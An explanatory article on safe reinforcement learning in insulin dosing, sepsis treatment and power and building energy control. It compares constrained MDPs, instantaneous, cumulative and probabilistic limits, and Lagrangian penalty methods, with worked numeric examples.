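# Safe reinforcement learning in healthcare and energy management: how safety constraints are handled

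## Reinforcement learning in hospitals and power systems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions, receives a number (the reward) after each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. The program isn't told which decision was right, so it has to learn by trial and error. This has worked very well in games, where losing does no harm. Hospitals and power systems also involve long series of decisions with delayed consequences, and researchers in both fields have adopted the method. But some decisions there are unacceptable however much reward they bring, such as a dose that drives a patient's blood sugar dangerously low or a switching order that blacks out a district. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep the program's decisions within such limits.

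### Two small examples

People with type 1 diabetes who receive insulin through a continuous infusion need the rate adjusted throughout the day. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) frames this adjustment as a reinforcement learning problem. Its virtual patients come from the UVA/Padova simulator, a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes that is used in place of animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin pumps.

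The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on, here the patient. The *state* is the environment's condition at a given moment. The agent observes only part of it: the current blood glucose, the current infusion rate, the time of day, and any carbohydrate the patient has eaten since the last observation. The *action* is the new infusion rate, from 0 to 0.5 units of insulin a minute. Each step lasts ten minutes. A run lasts 48 hours but stops early if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

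The *reward* takes more care. Frost and colleagues start from the Magni risk index, a formula that converts a glucose reading x into a risk score:

g(x) = 15.09 × (ln(x)^1.084 − 5.381)²

The score is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises on either side. Frost and colleagues subtract it from 5.1, which makes the result positive between roughly 70 and 180 mg/dL, the healthy range, and then multiply positive values by ten. An ideal reading therefore earns a reward of 51, while a reading of 300 earns about -17 and a reading of 50, which is a serious low, earns about -10. A run that stops early receives a penalty of 10,000. Five steps at 50 mg/dL roughly cancel the reward from one ideal step, so an agent could let glucose fall that low occasionally and still earn a high total reward. Frost and colleagues built this reward to study the timing of medical records, not to run a pump, and it works for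 that purpose. But it shows that a reward can look sensible and still allow a trade-off that no doctor would accept.

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Learning means changing the policy π so that the expected total of future rewards goes up:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the first reward, r₁ is the next, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Frost and colleagues set it at 0.99 per ten-minute step, so a reward an hour away keeps 94 per cent of its weight and a reward a day away keeps a little under a quarter. If γ were zero, only the next reading would matter, which would be useless for a drug that keeps working after the step in which the patient receives it.

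A *Markov decision process*, the field's standard mathematical model, consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, the discount factor and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. This assumption fits real patients badly. A glucose reading does not show how much of the earlier insulin is still active, and of two patients with the same reading, one may have rising glucose and the other falling. The usual remedy is to treat the problem as partially observable and to give the policy some memory, as Frost and colleagues did by adding a layer to their networks that carries information forward from earlier steps.

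The other example is a house with a battery and a heat pump, one of four test problems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). The state consists of the battery's charge, the indoor temperature, and the temperature of the water returning from the underfloor heating. The agent sets the power of the battery and the power of the heat pump. Reward falls as the electricity bill rises and as the room drifts from its target temperature. According to *Comprehensive Review on the Control of Heat Pumps for Energy Flexibility* (2025), rewards for heat pump control typically combine the cost of electricity with a penalty for thermal discomfort. Separate limits require the room to stay between 18 and 24 °C and the battery's charge to stay between empty and full.

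The agent in the house has to look ahead because charging the battery at noon costs money immediately and pays off only in the evening, when the price is higher. If only the next reward counted, charging would look like a loss. The problem grows quickly as the model gets closer to a real home. In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026), the state also includes solar output, purchase and feed-in prices, an electric vehicle that may or may not be at home, the status of the appliances, and day-ahead forecasts of weather and prices. The agent also controls the car and the appliances, and its reward counts wear on both batteries as well as the cost of grid power.

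### The surveys

Healthcare and energy researchers review their work on reinforcement learning separately. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers the methods and their uses in grid security, real-time operation and planning. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) covers systems from single power converters to large networks, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is limited to frequency, voltage and energy management. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, June 2025), a monograph in the Foundations and Trends series, gives more space to systems with several agents and to components that check safety while a controller runs. In medicine, *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*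 (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) is the broad early survey. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (2025) systematically reviews 46 clinical studies from 2014 to 2024. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, September 2026) organizes the field by the strength of the evidence behind a policy instead of by disease or algorithm. The general surveys start with *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015). *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) takes its applications mainly from driving and robotics. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) mentions both dose limits for patients and voltage limits for grids, but only in a list of examples. None of these works compares the two fields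 at any length.

### Which decisions researchers study

The most visible medical work is in intensive care, especially on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Zhao explains that sepsis became the recurring benchmark because choosing the doses hour after hour is a sequential decision with grave consequences, and there are large sets of records to learn from. The AI Clinician, a system from 2018, became known for its work on sepsis. Other groups work on mechanical ventilator settings, sedation, weaning from the ventilator, anaesthesia, and which laboratory tests to order. Applications over longer periods include chemotherapy, radiotherapy, electrical stimulation for epilepsy, and insulin treatment. The 46 studies in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical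 Applications Within Healthcare* are concentrated in endocrinology (largely diabetes), critical care, oncology and behavioural health.

Reinforcement learning in healthcare covers risks of very different sizes. Some programs don't act on a patient's body at all, but time the messages of a health app or allocate appointments, hospital beds or ambulances. In treatment studies, the program may only suggest a hypothesis to researchers, or it may advise a clinician or control a device directly. Zhao argues that we should demand more evidence the more immediate and irreversible the action is, which seems right.

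Energy applications differ mostly in scale, and Bui and colleagues group them that way. The smaller applications are power converters (the electronics that connect a solar panel or a battery to the grid), charging schedules for electric vehicles and stationary batteries, and the heating and cooling of buildings. The larger ones are microgrids, which can run cut off from the main network, and the distribution and transmission grids themselves. Decisions at this larger scale include voltage control, economic dispatch (setting each generator's output to minimize cost), restoring supply after an outage, and regulating frequency, which drifts whenever generation and demand are out of balance. In their review of power system control, Yu and colleagues date the first use of safe reinforcement learning in power systems to a 2020 study of vehicle charging.

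### Why trial and error is the problem

An agent learns *online* when it improves its policy by acting, either on the real system or on a simulation. To improve, it must sometimes choose actions whose effects it does not yet know. The simplest method, ε-greedy exploration, takes the action that currently looks best most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. Without exploration, the agent would keep repeating the first passable action it found. But the random choice ignores danger, and García and Fernández describe most exploration methods as "blind to the risk of actions". An agent that starts with no knowledge of its task also behaves worst at the beginning.

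A random action might set an insulin infusion to 0.5 units a minute, or 30 units an hour, for a patient whose glucose is already falling. On the grid, it might overload a power line. In a house, it would probably cause only a cold evening and a high energy bill, which is one reason energy researchers have been more willing to experiment on real buildings than on other real energy systems.

The amount of experience needed for training makes the problem worse. Frost and colleagues generated ten million ten-minute steps of simulated insulin treatment as training data, or about 190 years of care. A human supervisor who vetoed every dangerous action would help, but Yu and colleagues note in their work on power control that training can take millions of steps, too many for any expert to watch.

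Medical researchers mostly handle safety by using *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the program learns a policy only from recorded decisions, with no trial and error of its own. Hospital records show the patient's condition, what the doctors did, and what happened next. From many such sequences, the algorithm estimates which choices led to better outcomes and builds a policy from them. This training puts no patient at risk. However, doctors treat the sickest patients differently, for reasons that the records capture only in part, so a drug reserved for desperate cases can look as if it caused the deaths that follow it. The records also contain little data on treatments that doctors seldom chose, which a new policy may well recommend. A policy that looks good on old records may still not help patients, and only three of the 50 healthcare studies of this kind that Frost and colleagues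 reviewed included a prospective trial in people.

Energy researchers train agents in simulators instead, where a blackout does no harm. Su and colleagues distinguish simulators based on the physical equations of the grid from those based on data, such as a neural network trained to imitate the system. They find that training on real equipment is rare and place most of it in low-risk settings such as building energy management. Some energy work does learn offline from stored data, but Yu and colleagues exclude it from their review of power control because, they argue, research on offline learning has focused mainly on the mismatch between the data and the real system, and less on constraints.

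The two fields most likely diverged because engineers can describe mathematically, at least approximately, how a grid behaves, while physicians cannot do the same for a body. Yu and colleagues write in their 2019 healthcare survey that an accurate model of the human body and its response to treatment is difficult or even impossible to build. Diabetes is an exception that fits this explanation, since it has a simulator that regulators trust and researchers use. But the difference between the fields is one of degree. Bui and colleagues warn that solar and wind power have made large grids much harder to model accurately, in some cases nearly impossible. Su and colleagues add that parts of the power system, such as how companies bid in an electricity market, may have no explicit model at all. If a simulator has the dynamics wrong, a controller that respects every limit in simulation can still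 break one on the real network.

Both approaches move the danger out of training, but some of it remains when the policy is in use. This affects what "safe" should mean. García and Fernández, whose definition the field still uses, describe safe reinforcement learning as the process of "learning policies that maximize the expectation of the return" (the discounted total of rewards) in problems where the system must also perform acceptably, keep within safety limits, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

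The "and/or" in that last phrase makes this definition very broad. It covers methods that enforce safety limits at every step of learning on a live system, as well as methods that violate those limits throughout training in a simulator and respect them only afterwards. Before comparing two papers that both describe their methods as safe, one has to ask at which stage and on what system each method is safe.

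García and Fernández divided the methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores, for instance by starting from a teacher's demonstrations. Kushwaha and colleagues judge that one method of the first kind, the constrained Markov decision process, has since become the prevailing formalism. It keeps the reward but adds a separate cost for unsafe behaviour and limits that cost. For the insulin patient, this would mean taking low glucose out of the reward formula and giving it its own limit, so that good glucose control in the afternoon could no longer offset low glucose at night.

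## What counts as a safety constraint

### The constrained Markov decision process

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the program receives the separate cost at every step, alongside the reward r. This *constraint cost* c measures how far the step breaks a safety limit and is zero when the step keeps it. Someone also has to choose a bound d on the total cost. The problem is then to find the policy π that does the following:

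maximise J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

Eitan Altman set out the theory of constrained Markov decision processes in a 1999 book. These processes can have several costs, each with its own bound. An insulin controller might have one cost for low glucose and another for high glucose. A policy that meets every bound is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

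The discount factor γ makes later costs count for less. With the discount factor from the insulin example, dangerously low blood sugar a day into treatment counts for less than a quarter as much as it would at the start. An injury tomorrow is about as bad as an injury today, so discounting makes less sense for injuries than for money. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the cost its own discount factor, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost.

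The expectation E matters more, because it allows a policy to exceed the bound for some patients if the average stays within it. Kushwaha and colleagues recall Altman's result that the best policy in a CMDP may have to choose some of its actions at random. Suppose an aggressive treatment has an expected cost of 2, a cautious one has a cost of 0, and the bound is 1. If the aggressive treatment earns more reward, the best policy chooses between the two at random for each patient, with equal probability. The average cost is then 1, which meets the bound, but half the patients receive a treatment whose expected cost is twice the bound.

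### Instantaneous, cumulative, average and probabilistic limits

The CMDP formula is only one way to write a limit. Su and colleagues give formulas for several others in their review of power systems. An *instantaneous constraint* has to hold at every time step:

h(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ 0 for every t

Here h is positive when the step breaks the limit. For a glucose floor of 70 mg/dL, h is 70 minus the next reading. Some requirements, such as the balance between generation and demand, are equations instead, written g(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = 0.

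A *cumulative constraint* limits the expected total cost, as in the CMDP formula. An *average constraint* divides the undiscounted total by the number of steps T:

E[(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}) / T] ≤ d

If every run has the same length, a limit on the average cost per step is just a rescaled limit on the undiscounted total. The two differ for hospital stays, because the same average allows twice the total cost for a patient who stays twice as long. A power grid has no last step, so an undiscounted total could grow forever, and an average is the natural choice. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) deals with systems of this kind.

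A *probabilistic constraint* limits how often a run goes wrong. In Su and colleagues' version, the total cost must stay within d with a probability of at least ζ:

P[c₀ + c₁ + … ≤ d] ≥ ζ

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who train controllers for a humanoid robot and a drone, also write it as a limit on the chance of ever leaving a safe set of states:

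P[sₜ is safe for every t] ≥ 1 − δ

The two formulas agree when d is zero, since costs are never negative and a total of zero means that no step broke the limit. Because "for every t" is inside the probability, the requirement covers the whole run, which makes it demanding. A controller with a 99.9 per cent chance of staying within its limit at each ten-minute step, independently of the other steps, has only about an 87 per cent chance of completing a full day without a violation.

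Kushwaha and colleagues also list limits on *conditional value at risk*, which is the average cost in the worst few per cent of runs.

### Hard and soft limits, actions and states

A controller must never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one and incur a penalty. Constraints also differ in whether they apply at each moment (instantaneous) or to a total over time (cumulative). Authors often conflate these two distinctions, and Su and colleagues illustrate instantaneous and hard constraints as a single case, but any combination is possible. A limit on room temperature is instantaneous and soft if each minute outside the comfortable range incurs a small penalty. A limit on the total radiation an organ may receive over a course of treatment is cumulative and can be hard.

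Su and colleagues also base the label on the algorithm. They classify the voltage limit in one study as soft because the study's method, Lagrangian relaxation, cannot guarantee that the controller keeps to it. That label describes the method rather than the requirement. If equipment fails above a certain voltage, the limit is hard, even if the researchers chose an algorithm that cannot guarantee it.

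How hard a limit is to enforce also depends on whether it applies to an action or to the state that follows from it. Limits on actions are easy because the program chooses its own actions. If a pump may deliver at most 0.5 units of insulin a minute, the designer scales the network's output so that it cannot exceed that rate. A limit that depends on the patient's current condition is almost as easy if the program can measure that condition, because it can look up the limit before it acts.

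A limit on the resulting state is harder to enforce because the program must predict what its actions will do. To keep glucose above 70 mg/dL, it must predict the effect of an infusion, which depends on earlier insulin, meals and the patient. The effect is also delayed, so by the time a reading falls to 70, there may be no safe action left, since the pump can stop but cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. In a grid, the voltage at one point depends nonlinearly on the power flowing at many others. Su and colleagues call the search for actions that keep the state safe the primary challenge in training safe reinforcement learning for power systems.

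Some state limits can be converted into action limits with simple arithmetic. For example, a battery that can hold 10 kilowatt-hours and already contains 9 can charge at no more than 1 kilowatt over the next hour, ignoring losses. There is no comparable calculation for converting a limit on a septic patient's blood pressure into a limit on treatment.

### Equal costs, unequal harm

Engineers express grid voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, and a common safe range is 0.95 to 1.05. One of the studies that Su and colleagues review sets the constraint cost at a point in the network to the excess beyond that range:

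c = max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0)

With hourly steps and no discounting, five hours at 0.94 give a total violation of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, the same as one hour at 0.90. The study adds up violations over all points in the network, so five points at 0.94 for one hour would also total 0.05.

The glucose example is more alarming. *Magnetic resonance imaging changes in a 69-year old man* reports that the American Diabetes Association defines hypoglycaemia as plasma glucose below 70 mg/dL. If 70 is the floor and the cost is the shortfall, ten hourly readings of 65 have a total cost of 10 × 5 = 50, the same as a single reading of 20. According to *Severe hypoglycemic coma with radiological evidence of hypoglycemic encephalopathy*, mental function may begin to suffer at about 45 to 50 mg/dL, and coma typically comes with sustained or profound lows, often below 30. Ten hours at 65 can do harm, since repeated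 lows can dull a patient's ability to notice the next one, but only the reading of 20 is life-threatening.

The table applies different limits to the two patients over one day of hourly readings. All the other readings are in range.

| Limit | Ten readings of 65 | One reading of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall at most 50 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Average shortfall at most 2.1 per reading | Keeps it | Keeps it |
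| At most five readings below 70 | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| No reading below 70 | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| No reading below 50 | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Total of squared shortfalls at most 1,000 | Keeps it (250) | Breaks it (2,500) |

A bound on the total or the average cannot separate the two patients, because their totals are equal. A count of low readings separates them but ranks the patient in mortal danger as safer. An instantaneous limit works only if its floor is low enough to allow the mild case. The same is true of voltage, where a floor of 0.93 would separate the two cases but a floor of 0.95 would not.

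Probabilistic limits and limits on conditional value at risk do not help by themselves, because they address differences between runs, while the problem here is how the cost adds up within a run. If the limits apply to the total cost, both patients still have a total of 50. If they apply to the chance of any reading below 70, each patient counts as one failed run.

Squaring the shortfall helps because it makes depth count for more than duration, but how steeply the penalty rises with depth also matters. The Magni risk index, which Frost and colleagues used to build their reward for insulin treatment, also rises faster than the shortfall. Yet ten readings of 65 give a total risk of about 69, while one reading of 20 gives about 66, so even a clinical risk score can put the two patients in the wrong order when a program sums it over time.

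### Typical constraints in the two fields

| Constraint | What it limits | When it applies | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power balance | Actions and state together | Every instant | Hard |
| Line limits | Resulting state | Every instant, sometimes with a short allowance | Soft for brief overloads, hard for large ones |
| Battery charge | Resulting state, easily predicted | Every instant | Hard |
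| Room temperature | Resulting state | Every instant or in total | Usually soft |
| Dose ceiling | Action | Each dose, sometimes also the total | Usually hard |
| Rate of dose change | Action, given the previous dose | Between consecutive steps | Usually soft |
| Physiological bounds | Resulting state | Every instant | Soft near the threshold, hard far beyond it |

In energy management, the constraints are fairly settled. Su and colleagues treat power balance, equipment limits and storage capacity as hard constraints. They treat the satisfaction of electric vehicle owners and the voltage at certain points as soft constraints, because the aim is only to come close to a standard value. Power balance is unusual because it holds physically even when the controller's schedule violates it. If the controller schedules too little generation, the frequency falls until something else makes up the difference.

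The constraints in the medical entries are harder to define. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous scenarios for the AI Clinician, the sepsis system. One is giving the maximum vasopressor dose, above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute, to a patient whose mean arterial pressure is already over 95 mm Hg. Another is giving no vasopressor and at most 20 millilitres of fluid per hour when the pressure is under 55 mm Hg. Both amount to limits on which actions are allowed in a given patient state, so a program could easily enforce them.

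It is hard to know whether the thresholds are right. Festor and colleagues found no expert consensus on them, and some patients, such as those with brain injuries, may need a high blood pressure. In the hospital records, doctors left a pressure under 55 untreated in this sense at 15,630 of 29,089 decision points. A hard constraint would therefore forbid something that doctors did more than half the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Instead of imposing a hard constraint, Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous decision, which makes the limit soft.

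In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) set physiological bounds for septic patients, requiring oxygen saturation of at least 92 per cent and urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram an hour. They write that conventional sepsis studies had constrained neither actions nor physiological states, which slightly overstates the case given the work of Festor and colleagues. They also measure how sharply each policy changes doses from step to step and compare this with ordinary care, but they do not limit these changes.

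### Whether a limit on expected cost is enough

Yan and colleagues state the bounds on oxygen and urine as instantaneous thresholds, but the problem they solve limits the expected cumulative cost, averaged over patients. They therefore report how much a policy reduces the share of unsafe states compared with ordinary care, rather than whether it eliminates them. Zhao argues that limits on expected cost may not be enough in clinical use when a rare violation is severe, and that clinician authority and limits on individual actions may also be necessary.

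*SteinGate* (2026) explains that a policy can satisfy a limit on average cost by offsetting rare catastrophes against many safe runs. Suppose the limit is an expected total glucose shortfall of 1 mg/dL per patient, measured below 70 mg/dL. Under one policy, every patient has a single low reading of 69. Under another, one patient in 50 has a single low reading of 20 and the rest stay in range. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, so both meet the limit. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection for robots, where a single collision can be catastrophic.

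In this example the harm averages out across patients, whereas in the example with ten readings of 65 it averaged out over time within one patient. A limit on conditional value at risk can exclude the second policy here, because the average cost in the worst 2 per cent of cases is 50 under that policy and 1 under the first. A lower, hard floor would prevent both problems. Tightening the bound on expected cost only makes the catastrophe rarer, unless the bound is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so an expected cost of zero means violations have probability zero, and the cumulative limit becomes a hard one.

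Zhao adds that designers should not represent hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* uses a reward that allows this kind of trade-off. The program gains 15 points if the patient has no kidney injury within three days of surgery and loses 15 otherwise. It also loses 1.75 points for each step in which mean arterial pressure is below 65 mm Hg or 20 per cent below the patient's baseline. Avoiding kidney injury therefore offsets about 17 steps of low blood pressure. That trade-off may be reasonable for a mild drop, but the penalty is the same at 64 mm Hg as at 30.

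One of two reasons Su and colleagues give for using cumulative limits in power systems is that brief excesses are sometimes acceptable, for example in storage scheduling, in planning, and for certain voltage and line limits. Real grids have rules that allow this. Under the European standard EN 50160, as Schneider Electric's *Supply voltage variations* summarises it, every ten-minute voltage average must stay between 85 and 110 per cent of the nominal value, but up to 5 per cent of the averages in a week, or about eight hours' worth, may fall below 90 per cent. Grid2Op, a simulator that researchers use to train grid controllers, has a similar rule for lines. By default, it disconnects a line after two time steps above its thermal limit, but does so at once if the flow reaches a higher threshold, such as twice the limit.

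These rules only partly support Su and colleagues. They allow brief excesses, but they limit duration and depth separately, so a single very deep excess breaks them no matter how many hours pass without another. A limit on the total excess would allow a very deep excess if it were short enough, so it poorly reflects the rules that are supposed to justify it. Su and colleagues themselves concede that cumulative limits may miss some safety requirements, and that most constraints in power systems must hold at every instant.

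Their other argument, that cumulative limits make the problem solvable, is stronger. Expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so reward minus a weighted cost is just another reward, which ordinary algorithms can maximise. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier. Stricter limits lack this advantage. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that constraints which must hold with probability 1 can cause problems for dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. McMahan and Zhu (2024) proved hardness results for limits that must hold at every step with certainty, though they also found approximations.

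Wachi and colleagues take almost the opposite view, that instantaneous constraints are easier to handle than cumulative ones, both in theory and in practice. Which kind is easier probably depends on whether the designer has a good model of the next step. A program with such a model can check an instantaneous limit without tracking past costs. Without the model, it cannot determine which actions are safe, but it can still estimate an average cost from experience. Grid engineers often have such a model and doctors usually do not, so strict limits on the patient's state are hardest to enforce in medicine, where rare violations matter most.

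### How the formulations relate

Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations. Three limit an expected value: the total cost, the number of visits to unsafe states, or the cost at each step. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The other three must hold with probability 1. They limit the total cost, the cost at each step with a fixed threshold, or the cost at each step with a threshold that changes over time. An "instantaneous" constraint can therefore still be an average over patients if it limits only the expected cost at each step.

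Their main tool is the remaining budget. Without discounting, it is the bound minus everything spent so far:

ηₜ = d − (c₀ + c₁ + … + cₜ₋₁)

The total cost stays within the budget d exactly when the cost at each step is no larger than the budget remaining. A cumulative limit is therefore equivalent to an instantaneous limit whose threshold shrinks as costs accumulate. For example, suppose the glucose budget is 50 and the cost of a reading is the number of points it falls below 70. Six readings of 65 use 30 of the budget and leave 20, so the next reading may not fall below 50.

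Wachi and colleagues conclude that the stepwise limit on expected cost can express the other two limits on expected values. Similarly, among the limits that must hold with probability 1, the stepwise limit with a changing threshold can express the other two. The first result is limited because its threshold depends on the policy's own expected cost and so can't be fixed in advance.

The conversion also keeps every fault of the original limit. The whole budget of 50 is still available at the first reading, so a reading of 20 is allowed. To avoid this, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* makes the threshold depend on the remaining time as well as the remaining budget. For example, if a program split the 50 evenly over ten hourly readings, the first reading could not fall below 65. This constraint is stricter than the cumulative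 one, so the two are no longer equivalent.

The probability of ever being unsafe can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, since each failed run contains at least one such step. A limit on the expected number is therefore a *conservative approximation*, meaning that any policy that meets it also meets the same limit on the probability. A policy can, however, meet the limit on the probability without meeting it on the expected number. For example, if one patient in a hundred has a low and each low lasts ten steps, the probability is 0.01 but the expected number is 0.1, so the policy meets a limit of 0.05 on the probability but exceeds the same limit on the expected number.

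This explains an apparent conflict with *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which describes the cumulative constraint as the more lenient form. It is lenient if the designer sets a generous bound, but a bound tight enough to guarantee the desired probability also rules out some policies that were safe enough. This fits the paper's finding that working with the probability directly gives a better balance of reward and safety. Yan and colleagues accepted the loss of some safe policies because they wanted their sepsis policy to stay, with high probability, among situations that the hospital records cover. They found that constraint intractable in most frameworks, so they used a limit on expected cost as a conservative substitute.

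Wachi and colleagues describe a trade-off between limits on expected values and limits that must hold with probability 1. The second kind is stricter and usually gives more safety but less reward, so the choice should depend on how much safety the problem requires. In practice it also depends on software. Wachi and colleagues note that the algorithms in widely used libraries mostly limit the total cost, either on average or with probability 1. Neither version can distinguish ten readings of 65 from one reading of 20 unless the researcher also changes how the cost grows with the shortfall.

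## Penalties and Lagrange multipliers

Most algorithms that limit the total cost do so by changing what the program maximises during training. The simplest change is a fixed penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the constraint cost from the reward at every step:

r′ = r − w·c

The designer chooses the weight w before training starts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm does the rest.

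### Choosing the weight

Suppose the owner of a heated house will accept a shortfall of up to one kelvin-hour a day below the minimum room temperature. A kelvin-hour is one hour spent one degree too cold, or half an hour spent two degrees too cold. Suppose also that a policy with a daily shortfall of C kelvin-hours saves 8C − C² cents of electricity compared with one that never lets the room get too cold. The saving peaks at 16 cents when C is 4. With a penalty of w cents per kelvin-hour, the program maximises 8C − C² − wC, so the best policy has a shortfall of 4 − w/2, or zero once w reaches 8.

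A weight of 1 only lowers the shortfall from 4 to 3.5. A weight of 8 or more keeps the room warm at all times, but the owner gives up the 7 cents a day that the permitted shortfall would have saved. Only a weight of 6 gives a shortfall of exactly 1. If the price of electricity then doubles, the saving becomes 16C − 2C², and the same weight of 6 gives a shortfall of 2.5. The designer has to find the weight by trial, and may have to do so again whenever the prices or the building change.

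*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) calls this a transferability problem and describes one way to avoid it. In a controller for an air-handling unit, the reward covers only room temperature, and separate logic overrides any action that would push carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million, so the carbon dioxide limit needs no weight in the reward.

Most designers of heating controllers use weights. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, cite Togashi's 2025 review of reward design for heating and cooling control, which found 68 reward structures in 79 studies, with weights chosen by trial and error. They add that studies usually report a single weight. When almost every study uses its own reward, readers cannot easily tell whether a controller saved energy because its algorithm was better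 or because its designer gave comfort less weight.

Medical rewards contain equally debatable numbers. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an insulin-dosing program that earns 0.2 points when glucose is between 140 and 180 mg/dL. The reward falls to −1 below 70 and at 220 or above. Readings of 20, 65 and 230 therefore all earn −1, although they are not equally dangerous. The reward also subtracts 0.001 times the square of the dose to discourage large doses.

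*Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* gives a reward of −10 for any glucose reading outside 80 to 180 mg/dL. The lowest reward within that range is −0.25, at the upper edge, so one reading just outside the range is penalized as much as 40 readings at that edge. The code also caps the infusion rate at 90 milliunits a minute, whatever the weights are.

The penalty for low glucose can be too large. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out that nobody can completely rule out low glucose in practice, so the reward has to trade it off against high glucose. With an unlimited penalty on low glucose, the best policy would give almost no insulin, which would eventually kill a patient with type 1 diabetes.

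### How a multiplier finds the weight

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. It combines the expected reward J(π) and the limit C(π) ≤ d of a constrained Markov decision process in one function:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The weight λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. To see why this function helps, imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the bound, the opponent can push L down without limit by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the bound, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the expected reward. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the solution of the constrained problem:

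max over π of [min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)]

It is much easier to work in the opposite order, fixing λ first and then finding the best policy for it, because that is ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the modified reward as:

r′ = r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d)

The term (1 − γ)d spreads the bound over the steps, since its discounted sum is d. This term does not depend on what the program does, so for a given λ the best policy is the same as under a fixed penalty of weight λ. Chemingui and colleagues note that optimizing over the policy first or over λ first gives the same answer if the program may choose at random among several policies and at least one policy stays strictly below the bound.

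Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the latest estimate of the policy's cost and η is a step size. The multiplier rises when C exceeds the bound and falls when C is below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

The table shows this update for the heated house, with d = 1 and η = 1. For simplicity, the program finds the best policy for the current λ in every round.

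| Round | λ | Shortfall C = 4 − λ/2 | Excess C − d | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 1.375 | 0.375 | 5.625 |

The excess halves each round, and λ approaches 6, the weight the designer would otherwise have to find by trial and error. If the price of electricity doubled, further training would raise λ to 12. But the policy exceeds the limit in every round of the table, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator to avoid leaving real occupants cold.

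### Oscillation

With a step size of 4, the multiplier in the same example never settles. It jumps from 0 to 12, falls to 8 and then to 4, and keeps alternating between those last two values. The shortfall then alternates between 0 and 2 kelvin-hours. Its average is 1, as the owner wanted, but every second policy has a shortfall of twice the limit.

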